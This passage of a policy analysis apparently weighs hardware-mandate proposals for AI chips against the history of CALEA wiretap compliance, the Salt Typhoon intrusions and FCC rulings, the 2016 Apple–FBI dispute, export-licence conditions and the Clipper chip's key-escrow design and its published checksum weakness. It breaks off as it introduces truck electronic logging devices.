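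Court records do not show how often carriers fell short, because the FBI had never filed an enforcement action under CALEA. An industry representative took this as proof that no carrier had ever failed in a way that lost important evidence. The FBI said it had not filed because the law already counted most of the unready switches as compliant, either because they dated from before 1995 and the government had not paid to upgrade them, or because the FCC had granted extensions. Local police said that an agency does not seek a court order when it knows the carrier cannot carry out the tap, and one official said he would have had to wait three months for a hearing. Complete failures were therefore the least likely to reach a court.

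### Taps that failed after upgrades

The most serious outages on record became public in October 2010. *U.S. Pushes to Ease Technical Obstacles to Wiretapping* (Savage 2010), published in the New York Times, reported that beginning in late 2008, one major carrier was unable to carry out more than 100 court-ordered wiretaps. The first interruptions lasted eight months, and a later one nine days. In 2010 a second major carrier could not comply with 14 orders during interruptions of nine days to six weeks. A law enforcement official told Savage that this carrier's system worked only sporadically and typically failed when the carrier upgraded its network.

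The official would not name either company, and security agencies were using both cases to argue for a tougher law, so this is one side's account. But it fits what police had told the auditors four years earlier about overnight upgrades. An intercept function depends on other software in the switch, and changing that software can disable the function without customers noticing.

FBI engineers helped both carriers with repairs, and the bureau was spending about $20 million a year on such help. Nobody fined either company. Officials told Savage that they avoided formal complaints because they needed the carriers' technicians to cooperate. Once a carrier's taps work again, it is back in compliance, even if taxpayers paid for the repair, and the matter is moot. A carrier therefore loses very little by skipping the testing and waiting for the police to report a fault.

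The Obama administration considered two remedies, neither of which Congress enacted. The first was to fine carriers after the fact or bill them for the government's technicians. The second was a new safe harbor for any carrier that showed a system to the FBI before launch and got the bureau to agree it was acceptable. This would have come close to third-party certification, except that the certifier would have been the customer and participation would have been voluntary. Albert Gidari, a lawyer for telecommunications firms, said companies would probably object to more government intervention in the design or launch of services because it could hurt innovation and competitiveness.

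### Policies on file with the FCC

The FCC does collect carriers' policies on interception. Section 105 of CALEA requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" can start only under a court order or other lawful authority, and only when one of its employees intervenes. Congress told the FCC to write rules for this. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a legal decision by what is now the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists what the rules must cover. Carriers have to set policies for supervising their staff, prevent unauthorized interception, keep secure and accurate records of every interception, and submit the policies to the FCC. The commission must review them and order changes to any that fall short of its rules.

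This gives the FCC documents to review but no equipment to examine. A carrier's policy could allow only two named employees to start a tap, while its switch accepts the command from anyone with the default password. The record-keeping duty is similarly weak, because a carrier can record an unauthorized interception only if its equipment or staff detect it.

### Weaknesses in the shared interface

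Outsiders have examined the security of CALEA equipment less often than its performance. The best-known public study is *Can They Hear Me Now?* (2009), by Sherr, Shah and three other computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania. They analysed the standard interface through which switches deliver intercepted calls to the police, and considered how the target of a tap could defeat it. Their experiments showed that a target could overload the link to the police without degrading the target's own service, and that police could then lose both the call records and the calls themselves. The researchers blamed poor design choices in the interception architecture and its protocols.

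In *Weaknesses in CALEA Wiretaps*, Blaze, one of the five, described the work as a sequel to a 2004 analysis of an older kind of wiretap, which attached to the telephone line. In *Accountable Wiretapping*, Bates, Butler and colleagues gave a more general diagnosis, that engineers often built CALEA wiretaps assuming that their operators were trustworthy and that targets would not try to evade them. They thought a more robust architecture might be possible but would mean re-engineering large parts of the telephone network.

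The years of argument over J-STD-025 had not fixed this problem. Under the safe harbor, a carrier that built the interface exactly to the standard complied with the law, even though the interface had this weakness. But because the standard was published, university researchers could analyse the interface and publish what they found. If each manufacturer had kept a private interface, the same kind of flaw might have been harder to find, but it would have affected fewer carriers.

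The evidence is thinner on flaws inside particular manufacturers' switches. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who has written about wiretapping for decades, says a senior National Security Agency (NSA) official told her that the agency had tested CALEA-compliant switches intended for the Defense Department and found security problems in every one. Her account is secondhand and does not describe the faults. If it is accurate, switches that met the law's requirements failed the first demanding security test they are known to have faced. The NSA was testing for a customer that could refuse to buy the switches, an option that carriers' subscribers did not have.

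### Salt Typhoon and what the hackers reached

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American communications companies. Opponents of mandated features in AI chips have since cited the case as a warning. The hackers infiltrated at least eight US companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries, according to the FCC's draft order *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). They got in through publicly known vulnerabilities and "other avoidable weaknesses", and did not need flaws unknown to the equipment's makers.

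Officials have been much less specific about wiretap systems. In a joint statement on November 13, 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The copying shows that the hackers reached data connected with surveillance orders.

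The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) goes further than the official statement and says the hackers gained access to the wiretap requests themselves. That reading is plausible, but the official wording could also refer to the customer records that police had asked for. Neither statement establishes that the hackers switched on an intercept function, listened to anyone through one, or used one to break in. Access to the requests alone would be damaging, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which of its agents the FBI was watching.

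### The FCC's ruling of January 2025 and its reversal

The FCC responded on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, by ruling on what section 105 requires. It held that carriers must prevent all unauthorized interception, whoever carries it out, and that this duty covers how they run their networks as well as what equipment they buy. Earlier readings had focused on who may start a wiretap. According to the FCC's later summary of the ruling (FCC, 2025), carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, setting a minimum password strength, limiting access by role and requiring multifactor authentication. Carriers that left known vulnerabilities unpatched would also appear not to comply.

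The ruling applied these measures to a carrier's whole enterprise because, the FCC reasoned, an intruder who gets into a billing system or a supplier's account can move from there to a well-protected switch. The ruling took effect immediately. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chair at the time, called the existing rules out of date and said "We do not have the luxury of waiting", according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024). The FCC also proposed rules that would have required cybersecurity plans from a much wider group of companies, from broadcasters to satellite operators.

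Three trade associations, representing mobile, cable and broadband companies, asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC opposed them. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission rescinded the ruling and dropped the proposed rules. The FCC gave several legal reasons:

- Section 105 covers interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", and the ruling had extended it to the whole network.
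- Courts have generally read "interception" to mean capturing a communication while it is in transit. Passwords and access controls also protect stored data, which section 105 does not cover.
- The FCC can enforce rules that it has adopted under CALEA, but only courts can enforce the Act directly. The ruling had announced duties without adopting a rule, and without asking for public comment.

The order quotes the design bar in its background section but does not rely on it. The bar would have fit poorly anyway, because it restrains law enforcement agencies and applies to the wiretap capabilities in section 103.

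The point about switching premises is strong, because those words are in the statute and the January ruling depended on reading them to mean very little. But the distinction between stored and moving data leads to an awkward result. A record of whom the police are tapping is stored data, so on this reading a hacker who copies it has not intercepted anything, and section 105 does not require the carrier to stop him. Section 103(a)(4) seems to address that theft more directly, since it requires carriers to protect information about the government's surveillance. The FCC could presumably have started with section 103, because it put those requirements into its own rules in 2006 so that it could enforce them.

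The policy reasons in the November order are less convincing. The FCC called the January ruling vague and inflexible, and faulted it for offering no guidance on which vulnerabilities carriers should fix first. It also considered the ruling a poor response to a sophisticated attack by a foreign state. Yet the FCC wrote in its draft order that the hackers had used publicly known vulnerabilities, and patching those was one of the few things the January ruling specifically required. The complaint about vagueness is fairer when applied to the ruling's broader requirement to follow "best practices", which left carriers to work out which practices counted.

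The commission preferred voluntary cooperation. In an October 2025 letter, the trade associations reported that carriers had sped up patching, reviewed remote access, hunted for intruders and started sharing threat information. Carr agreed in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that the government had to act, but objected to acting merely for show. Gomez replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

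Outsiders cannot easily tell which of them is right, because the main evidence that carriers improved their security is the carriers' own letter. AT&T and Verizon both declared their networks secure in December 2024. In June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked them for documents to prove it, and neither company provided any, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC to Roll Back Network Protection*. In its November order, the FCC itself acknowledged that hackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities.

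On July 29, 2026, GAO concluded that the FCC had to submit the November reversal to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send Congress a new rule before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. The FCC had not sent the order, which it regarded as a decision in an individual case that merely restored the earlier position. GAO found that the order was a rule because it applied to every carrier under CALEA and set out how the FCC would interpret CALEA in future.

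In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would establish voluntary security practices and independent certification for telecommunications companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Certification would give customers and regulators better evidence than a company's own assurance, but the carriers with the weakest security have the least reason to apply, so a voluntary scheme may miss them. The outlook for cybersecurity legislation in general is uncertain. On November 18, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) reported that several bipartisan bills were in limbo after Democrats boycotted a committee session.

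### The mandate, the freedom of design and the missing tests

This record has at least three possible explanations, which would call for different remedies. Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and colleagues blame the mandate itself. They argue that CALEA made wiretapping easier for everyone, not only the police, and that Congress ignored experts who had warned of the danger. Their example is the "Athens Affair", in which somebody used the intercept function built into a Greek mobile network to listen to senior officials, including the prime minister. Leaving that function out of a switch removes the risk of someone hijacking it, which even very good testing could only reduce. But CALEA doesn't apply in Greece, so the case is evidence about built-in interception in general, not about who should design it.

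Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem. American carriers received court orders and helped with wiretaps long before 1994, and they would have records of them today even without CALEA. The hackers also stole ordinary call records, which carriers keep for their own purposes. CALEA may have contributed mainly by concentrating the risk. Controlling every tap remotely from one location saved the police a great deal of time, but an intruder who reached that location could use the same controls.

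Carriers' freedom to choose a design explains the delivery problems, since each carrier picked a method that suited it and the police paid for the difference. It probably also explains some of the flawed software, because programmers had to interpret a broad standard for many different networks. It is a poor explanation for the weakness that Sherr and colleagues found, which was in the specification that carriers shared. There is little reason to think that a government specification would have been safer. J-STD-025 took many of its requirements from the FBI's interface document, and the FBI complained mostly that the standard gave the police too little information. As for Salt Typhoon, carriers can leave known vulnerabilities unpatched no matter who designed their wiretap equipment.

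The third explanation, the lack of an enforced security requirement and of outside testing, fits more of the evidence. CALEA imposes security duties in sections 103(a)(4) and 105, but carriers never have to show that they meet them. Taps could stay broken for months after an upgrade because nobody had to retest them. The NSA's reported results suggest that the equipment had faults that testing could find.

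But testing would have needed to go well beyond a single inspection. The FBI inspected the software it paid for, and carriers still complained of flaws, though some may have been in software the bureau never saw. A test before sale would not have caught a function that failed after a later upgrade. And a test of the intercept function alone would have missed weaknesses elsewhere in the carrier's network, where intruders would probably enter, according to the January 2025 ruling.

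## Apple and the FBI, 2016: how far the bar reaches

SBC had stretched the design bar to excuse a delay. Apple made a much broader claim in 2016, when it cited the bar to oppose a court order to write software that would weaken one of its phones. Part of the dispute was whether the bar generally prohibits government-dictated designs or only limits what CALEA authorizes.

### The software the FBI wanted

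In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook took part in an attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had his work iPhone, a search warrant, and consent from the county that employed him and owned the phone, but it did not have the passcode. The phone was set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses, so agents could not safely try every combination.

On February 16, 2016, the U.S. Department of Justice asked a federal court to order Apple to help search an iPhone, because Apple had "the exclusive technical means" to do so. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the order the same day, before hearing from Apple. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, she required Apple to remove the auto-erase function and the limit on passcode attempts, and indicated that Apple might have to write custom software. An iPhone rejects system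 software without Apple's cryptographic signature, so Apple would have to sign the software before loading it onto the phone. The FBI could then find the passcode by trial and error.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) called the order modest because the software would run on a single phone at Apple's headquarters and Apple could choose the least burdensome way to comply. Apple estimated that the job might take as few as six employees and as little as two weeks. Apple called the product "GovtOS" and warned that the same legal theory would let courts order software that tracked a phone's location or eavesdropped through it.

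### Why the government relied on the All Writs Act

CALEA did not help the FBI, because it requires telephone carriers to prepare their networks for live interception, and the FBI wanted data already stored on a phone. Other statutes require companies to help with wiretaps and pen registers, but Congress has imposed no similar duty for ordinary search warrants. The Obama administration had discussed updating CALEA, but in October 2015 FBI Director James Comey told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation for the time being.

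The government turned instead to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work, provided the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it to fill gaps that Congress did not foresee. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the Act to order a telephone company to help install a pen register. Judges applying that decision consider how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the government needs the help.

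The government argued that Congress had not limited this power for phones. *CALEA Limits the All Writs Act* (Gidari, 2016) quotes the government's claim that "there is no statute that specifically addresses the issue of Apple's assistance". Apple replied that CALEA did address it.

### A prohibition or a limit on one statute

Apple first made the argument in its February 25 motion to vacate the order. In the passage that MacDailyNews (2016) reprinted, Apple said CALEA barred the government from dictating a specific equipment design to communications providers or equipment manufacturers. In its March 15 reply brief, Apple (2016) accused the government of seeking "authority that Congress has expressly and impliedly rejected through CALEA".

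In its reply brief, Apple relied on three parts of section 103(b). It said the design bar protected it as a provider of electronic communication services, because people send and receive messages through iMessage and Mail. It also said that CALEA's duties do not apply to information services, which it also provides. And it pointed out that even carriers seldom have to decrypt their customers' messages. Apple argued that Congress could hardly have spared carriers that work while leaving courts free to impose it on a company with no duties under CALEA. It quoted Louis Freeh, the FBI director in 1994, who had assured Senator Leahy that companies would only have to hand over the bits as they had them. If the bits were encrypted, Freeh said, "that is my problem".

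Apple overstated the design bar when it wrote that CALEA "prohibits" law enforcement agencies from requiring a specific design. The U.S. Code says that CALEA "does not authorize" them to require one.

The government built its argument on that difference. The bar, it wrote, "limits only the authority given" to law enforcement agencies by CALEA, and "does not destroy any existing authority". It gave four reasons why the bar did not reach Pym's order, and they are of uneven strength:

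- **The order rested on the All Writs Act.** This is the best of the four, because it follows directly from the bar's wording.
- **A court issued the order, and the bar restrains only agencies.** This is literally true. But the FBI had asked for the order and got it within a day, without opposition. If court orders never count, an agency can obtain from a judge a design that it could not demand itself.
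- **The order did not dictate a specific design.** Apple called this baseless, since the order told it to create specific software with specific capabilities. Apple's answer proves too much, because CALEA also tells carriers what their equipment must be capable of, and Congress evidently did not consider that a specific design. On the other hand, an order to switch off two named protections in an existing operating system leaves an engineer much less choice than a duty to isolate a call.
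- **The order was not directed at any product or company the bar protects.** The government accepted that iMessage was a communication service but said the order did not affect how it ran. Apple replied that the passcode was part of the same operating system, and that stored iMessages were among the things the FBI wanted to read.

Albert Gidari, the telecommunications lawyer, answered the last point more simply in a later post published by Stanford CIS (2016), a law school research center. He argued that a phone is telecommunications equipment, so the bar protects Apple as its manufacturer. He may be right, but this shows only that Apple is among the protected companies, not that the bar limits the All Writs Act as well as CALEA.

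Apple's better argument did not depend on the bar's wording. Apple said Congress had written a detailed set of surveillance laws, had decided in each who must help the police and how, and had repeatedly declined to add the power the FBI wanted. The government replied that a court may use the All Writs Act unless another statute specifically addresses the issue. It said CALEA did not, because CALEA concerned live interception and, as Judge Tatel had written in 2000, Congress meant it to preserve the status quo. The government also warned against drawing conclusions from bills that Congress never passed, since Congress may have thought the power already existed.

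### What Orenstein decided in New York

A judge in a parallel case accepted Apple's broader argument while the California briefs were still coming in. On February 29, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein (2016), in *In re Apple, Inc*, refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone that drug agents had seized from Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case. The phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could unlock it without creating a new product. Apple had given this kind of help under court order at least 70 times and supplied technical wording for the order in Feng's case. It objected only after Orenstein declined to sign the order without hearing from the company.

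Orenstein's main holding was that a court may not use the All Writs Act to confer a power that Congress has considered and decided not to grant. He found that Congress had considered the power the government sought in the years since CALEA. The government read the Act's phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" to cover any order that Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein thought this reading made most of the phrase superfluous. He also pointed out that it would let a judge grant a power the day after every member of Congress had voted against a bill granting it.

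He discussed CALEA only as a fallback, to show that Apple would probably win even on the government's reading. He quoted all three limitations in section 103(b), including the design bar, but relied on the exemption for information services in section 103(b)(2)(A). He thought CALEA's definition of that term easily covered Apple because of products such as iTunes and iMessage. He conceded that CALEA was not comprehensive by itself, but thought that CALEA and the statutes on stored data and on assistance with surveillance together implied that Congress had decided not to impose this duty on Apple, though he called even that conclusion "a close call".

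The design bar therefore played almost no part in Orenstein's reasoning. He described it as a limit on law enforcement's ability to prescribe or constrain what communications companies offer, never returned to it, and did not say whether it applies outside CALEA. His decision is good authority for the view that Congress's refusal to grant a power can matter, but it offers little support for reading the bar as a general prohibition.

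A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The government appealed to a district judge on March 7, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. It dropped the case in April, after someone gave it Feng's passcode.

### Why San Bernardino ended without a ruling

On March 10 the government told Pym in the California case that "Apple alone can remove those barriers". On March 21, the day before the scheduled hearing, it asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and on March 29 Pym vacated her order. She had issued it before Apple could respond, and the hearing never took place, so she never ruled on what CALEA meant.

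Orenstein had already doubted the government's claims that it needed Apple's help. In another Brooklyn case, the government had said the Department of Homeland Security had technology to override an iPhone's passcode. In Feng's case it first said it could not get in without Apple, and later that its tool risked erasing the phone. Orenstein found the statements too inconsistent to rely on. The government may have been describing different phones accurately, but a judge had no easy way to check what its engineers could do.

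A later dispute also failed to clarify the law. In 2018 a federal judge in Fresno, California, reportedly refused to hold Facebook in contempt for declining to help investigators wiretap voice calls on Messenger. The court kept the ruling sealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the design bar played any part.

### Licence conditions as another route

A company that relies on a design bar should assume that the government's narrow reading could win, since it fits the statute's wording better. The agency may then be able to use a different statute.

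The FBI had done something similar to Lavabit, a small email provider, in 2013. According to the court opinion in Open Casebook's *The Encryption Debate* (2023), investigators wanted data about one user's messages. They first got an order under the pen register statute, which requires a provider to give technical assistance. When Lavabit did not comply, they got a warrant under a second statute for its private encryption keys, which protected more than 400,000 users. Lavabit offered to collect the data itself for $2,000 and hand it over after 60 days. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not verify its accuracy if Lavabit collected it. An appeals court upheld contempt penalties against Lavabit in 2014, largely because the company had not raised its objections properly in the trial court. The government never told Lavabit to adopt a particular design, but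 anyone with the keys could defeat the company's existing one.

BIS has a more direct route through export licensing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, BIS decides which chips need a licence for which destinations, and it can attach conditions to the licences it grants. An exporter that breaks a condition violates the regulations.

Suppose Congress passed a chip law stating that "nothing in this Act" authorizes BIS to require a specific design. A company then applies to export 10,000 chips, and BIS approves the sale on condition that every chip runs a named location-reporting program. BIS's authority to set that condition comes from the 2018 Act, so by the reasoning of the government's brief against Apple, the chip law's bar would not apply.

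BIS would probably be in a stronger position than the FBI was. Orenstein's ruling depended on the phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", which limits the All Writs Act but not export licensing. The FBI was also trying to force a company that had no part in the crime to help it, whereas an exporter is asking for permission and can refuse the condition by giving up the sale. An exporter could still argue, as Apple did, that Congress had considered granting the power and chosen not to. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions, and few companies would want to sue the agency that decides their next application.

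The process would also be much less open than the dispute over J-STD-025, in which privacy groups could petition the FCC and challenge its order in court. The 2018 Act generally keeps licence applications confidential, so BIS could agree on a design with one exporter without any outside engineer examining it.

A licence condition applies only to the exports that the licence covers, and it cannot add circuitry to chips already made. BIS would find it easier to require software, reports or inspections. If it demanded the same hardware feature in many licences, though, a manufacturer might well build the feature into every chip to avoid two production lines.

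To close this route, a chip bill's rules of construction would have to forbid BIS from requiring a specific design under any law, including as a licence condition. Even then, companies would learn which designs won approval and propose those. Such a broad bar would also stop BIS from insisting on a proven design when a manufacturer's own was weak. Congress could reduce this problem by letting BIS make a licence conditional on the chip passing an independent test, whatever design the manufacturer chose.

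## The Clipper chip: a design the government wrote itself

Letting BIS insist on a proven design would help only if the government could come up with a good one. While Congress was working on CALEA, the NSA designed an encryption chip for telephones and kept much of the specification secret. The White House announced it in April 1993 as the Clipper chip. The chip was meant to protect calls from eavesdroppers but let police with a court order decrypt them.

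### AT&T's telephone and the FBI's order

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the conversation. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard cipher with a 56-bit key. Police who tapped a call between two of these boxes could not have understood it.

Sessions (1993), then FBI director, sent the White House's National Security Council a plan to buy 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million, with the NSA's new chip in place of DES. Blaze (2011) wrote in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government offered the purchase as an incentive for AT&T to cooperate, and that AT&T then recalled the DES models. Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time and later helped find the weakness in CALEA's delivery interface.

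He also wrote that the NSA drew up its plans in a hurry. That can't be true of the whole design, because the classified report specifying the cipher dates from May 1991.

### How the chip gave police access

The chip encrypted each call with a classified cipher called Skipjack, using an 80-bit session key that the two telephones agreed on for that call alone. The key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, which gave Skipjack about 16 million times as many possible keys.

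Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, programmed in at the factory. Two escrow agents, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, each held one component of that key, and neither component was any use without the other.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits);
- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
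- a checksum, which let the receiving chip detect a false or altered field (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a family key, which was the same in every Clipper chip. Police who had recorded a call would use the family key to decrypt the field and read the serial number. They would take that number and their court authorization to the two escrow agents and combine the two components into the unit key. They would then use the unit key to recover the session key, which decrypted both sides of the conversation.

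To make sure that users sent the field, the designers built the receiving chip to decrypt nothing until it had accepted a valid one. To keep people from copying Skipjack without the escrow feature, they put everything in tamper-resistant hardware. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes federal technical standards. Its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required the chip to be "highly resistant to reverse engineering" but gave no way to measure resistance. NIST estimated that a specialized laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million would need one to four years to reverse-engineer the existing chip.

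### A standard that nobody had to follow

The Secretary of Commerce approved the design as a federal standard in February 1994. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), its use was "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. Its practical effect was to let agencies specify escrowed encryption in their purchase orders without formally waiving the DES standard.

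The government also had leverage through export controls. US law treated encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. Officials offered Clipper as strong encryption that companies could export.

Clipper was therefore a voluntary design standard, unlike CALEA, which imposed a mandate but did not dictate a design. CALEA's design bar would not have stopped Clipper, since nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone. But a company that wanted to use the chip had no say in its design. The NSA held the classified specifications and approved the manufacture of chips, and NIST tested them. The NSA also chose not to let Clipper devices communicate securely with devices that had no escrow, although the National Research Council, which advises the US government, pointed out in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that it could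 have done so.

### The 16-bit checksum

The NSA gave Blaze a sample of Tessera, a computer card whose chip included all of Clipper's functions, and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. He wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack while sending the police a useless access field.

The card rejected a field if Blaze changed a single bit, and it rejected a genuine field left over from an earlier session. But a receiving chip does not have the other chip's unit key, so it can test only the checksum and cannot check whether the encrypted session key inside the field is real. A 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values, so a computer that keeps trying random fields will find one that passes by chance. Blaze's draft put the time at 28 minutes. A device that did this could communicate with any ordinary Clipper device using full-strength Skipjack encryption, and the police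 could recover nothing from the field it sent.

The New York Times put the finding on its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, stressed that the method did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. It also quoted Blaze's own comment that 28 minutes was too long to wait before a telephone call, and added that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use a different device or encrypt the call a second time. These points are fair, but in making the last one NIST also admitted that a voluntary chip would not stop a careful criminal.

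NIST said the designers had known about the weakness from the start. It gave their reasons in a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Manufacturers had opposed any checksum because one bit of the field garbled on the telephone line would block the call. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits. The designers had first planned a 25-bit serial number but lengthened it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum. With the shorter serial number, the checksum could have been seven bits longer, and the search would have taken 128 times as long, or about two and a half days at the speed Blaze reported.

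If this account is right, the flaw was a compromise rather than an oversight. Outsiders could not check the account against the classified design papers, and NIST gave it only after the newspaper story. But it is plausible, and NIST said the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the Tessera card.

The fact sheet also described the 16-bit length as openly disclosed, which is only partly right. Blaze knew the figure before he started his experiments, but the published standard does not include it. When a company asked NIST to add a general description of the field, with blanks for the lengths of the checksum and serial number, NIST answered that users did not need it.

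Blaze's method weakened the case for secrecy more than it weakened wiretapping. NIST had justified classifying Skipjack by arguing that secrecy would prevent anyone from building a device that used the cipher without escrow. Blaze found a way to use the cipher without escrow on the government's own chip, without learning anything about how the cipher worked.

Official testing was unlikely to catch the problem. Several outside experts with security clearances had examined Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it, but the weakness was in the access field. NIST tested whether devices conformed to its standards, and a chip with a 16-bit checksum did. Third-party certification against a design standard shows that a product matches the design, not that the design works. A tester could have found the flaw by trying to use the chip without giving police a working field, as Blaze did with one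 card.

### Who objected and who bought

NIST received comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals before it approved the standard, and nearly all opposed it. The individual comments are weak evidence of how buyers felt, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded most of them. The industry comments are more informative. Fifteen of the 22 organizations objected to the secret cipher, ten feared that escrow would infringe individual rights, and eight expected American companies to lose sales abroad. Some companies also objected that the standard ruled out software, which they thought would be cheaper and more useful.

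Foreign buyers had another reason to avoid Clipper, because both escrow agents were part of the US government. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy a product with an openly announced access feature. A few commenters told NIST that other countries would not accept a cipher they could not examine. NIST replied that American companies remained free to make other encryption products, but those products still faced the export controls that Clipper was supposed to ease.

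AT&T was the only company that ever produced a full product based on the system. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its 3600-series telephone devices, according to the National Research Council. Even that overstates Clipper's sales, because the series had four models and only two contained the chip:

| Model | Encryption | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| C | Clipper only; bought mainly by the US government | Yes |
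| F | AT&T's own exportable cipher | No |
| P | AT&T's exportable cipher and a stronger one it could not export | No |
| S | All three | Yes |

According to Blaze's photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. If the FBI's planned order for 9,000 devices went through in full, everyone else bought at most 6,000 devices of any model. AT&T did not mention Clipper prominently in its sales literature.

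The caption gives the device's high price, over $1,000, as part of the reason, but the chip can't have added much to it. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, and AT&T had quoted the FBI about $1,000 for the device with either DES or Clipper.

The escrow system was expensive to run for so few users. NIST had estimated that it would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to operate. Spread over 15,000 telephones, the operating cost alone comes to more than $1,000 per telephone per year. The same agents held keys for the Fortezza card, formerly called Tessera, which had better prospects because the Defense Department intended to use it for its own messages. The NSA asked for bids on 750,000 of those cards in 1995. A government can evidently create demand for its own design by using it, but that demand is little evidence that anyone else wants the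 design.

### Dictation, secrecy and the unpopular purpose

Clipper had a government-written design, a secret specification and a purpose that most buyers disliked, so its failure does not by itself show that all three were at fault.

Because there was only one design, every chip had the same short checksum, and a criminal who worked out how to defeat one could defeat them all. The chips also shared a family key, so anyone who extracted it from a single chip could read the serial number sent with every Clipper call and learn which devices were on the call, though not what people said. If several manufacturers had designed their own access fields, some might have chosen a longer checksum, and others might have chosen no checksum, since manufacturers had opposed having one at all.

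However, a design written by industry can also spread a flaw across many products, as the weakness in J-STD-025 showed. How far the flaw spreads depends on how many products use the design. The same uniformity makes checking easier, because researchers can examine one published design and their findings apply to every unit. For example, *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems*, by Cambridge researchers, described how a protocol the British government later proposed worked and identified serious faults, including in how it replaced compromised keys.

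Secrecy made this kind of review harder but did not prevent it. Blaze depended on the NSA's goodwill for his card, and he could not examine Skipjack itself, which the agency kept classified until 1998. Yet he circulated his paper only a year after the White House announced Clipper, while the weakness in J-STD-025, a published standard, did not become known for more than a decade. Publishing a design allows outsiders to examine it but does not guarantee that anyone will. Secrecy probably hurt sales more than it hurt review, since it was the complaint that most of the industry organizations shared.

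The government later gave up both the secrecy and the fixed hardware, which provides some evidence of how escrow would have fared without them. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore offered to work with industry on an escrow system that could run in software and would not rely on a classified cipher. Draft export rules of November 1995 let companies use any unclassified cipher with a key of up to 64 bits if government-approved agents held the keys. They also required that the product resist attempts to disable or bypass the escrow feature, without prescribing how. These rules were much closer to a performance standard, but escrow was still not widely adopted. By the end of the decade the government had abandoned it and relaxed the export controls.

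The comparison is imperfect, because the revised scheme also limited customers to shorter keys than Clipper's. But it suggests that Clipper's purpose was the main obstacle. Blaze likewise thought that a sounder mechanism would not have saved key escrow, since the store of keys would have attracted thieves and software was making encryption almost free. DES offers some further support, because it shows that buyers would accept a federal encryption standard without escrow. In 1993 Sessions reported that makers of telephone encryption devices used it almost exclusively. But its success is weak evidence about designs that the government writes itself, because IBM designed DES, with advice from the NSA, before the government made it a standard.

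For AI chips, the flaw in Clipper's checksum is stronger evidence than its poor sales. Telephone buyers could ignore Clipper, but a company that needs an export licence cannot ignore a feature the licence requires. A mandate could put a flawed design into every exported chip, and customers who wanted to evade the location check would have no reason to report the flaw.

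## Truck logging devices: a tracking mandate that makers certify themselves

Trucking companies already have to install a tracking device, called an electronic logging device (ELD), that some of them would like to defeat. It connects to a truck's engine computer and records driving time and the truck's location. The law limits driving hours because tired drivers crash. But a company earns money only while its trucks are moving, so a device that lets drivers work past the limit may be worth more to it than an accurate one.

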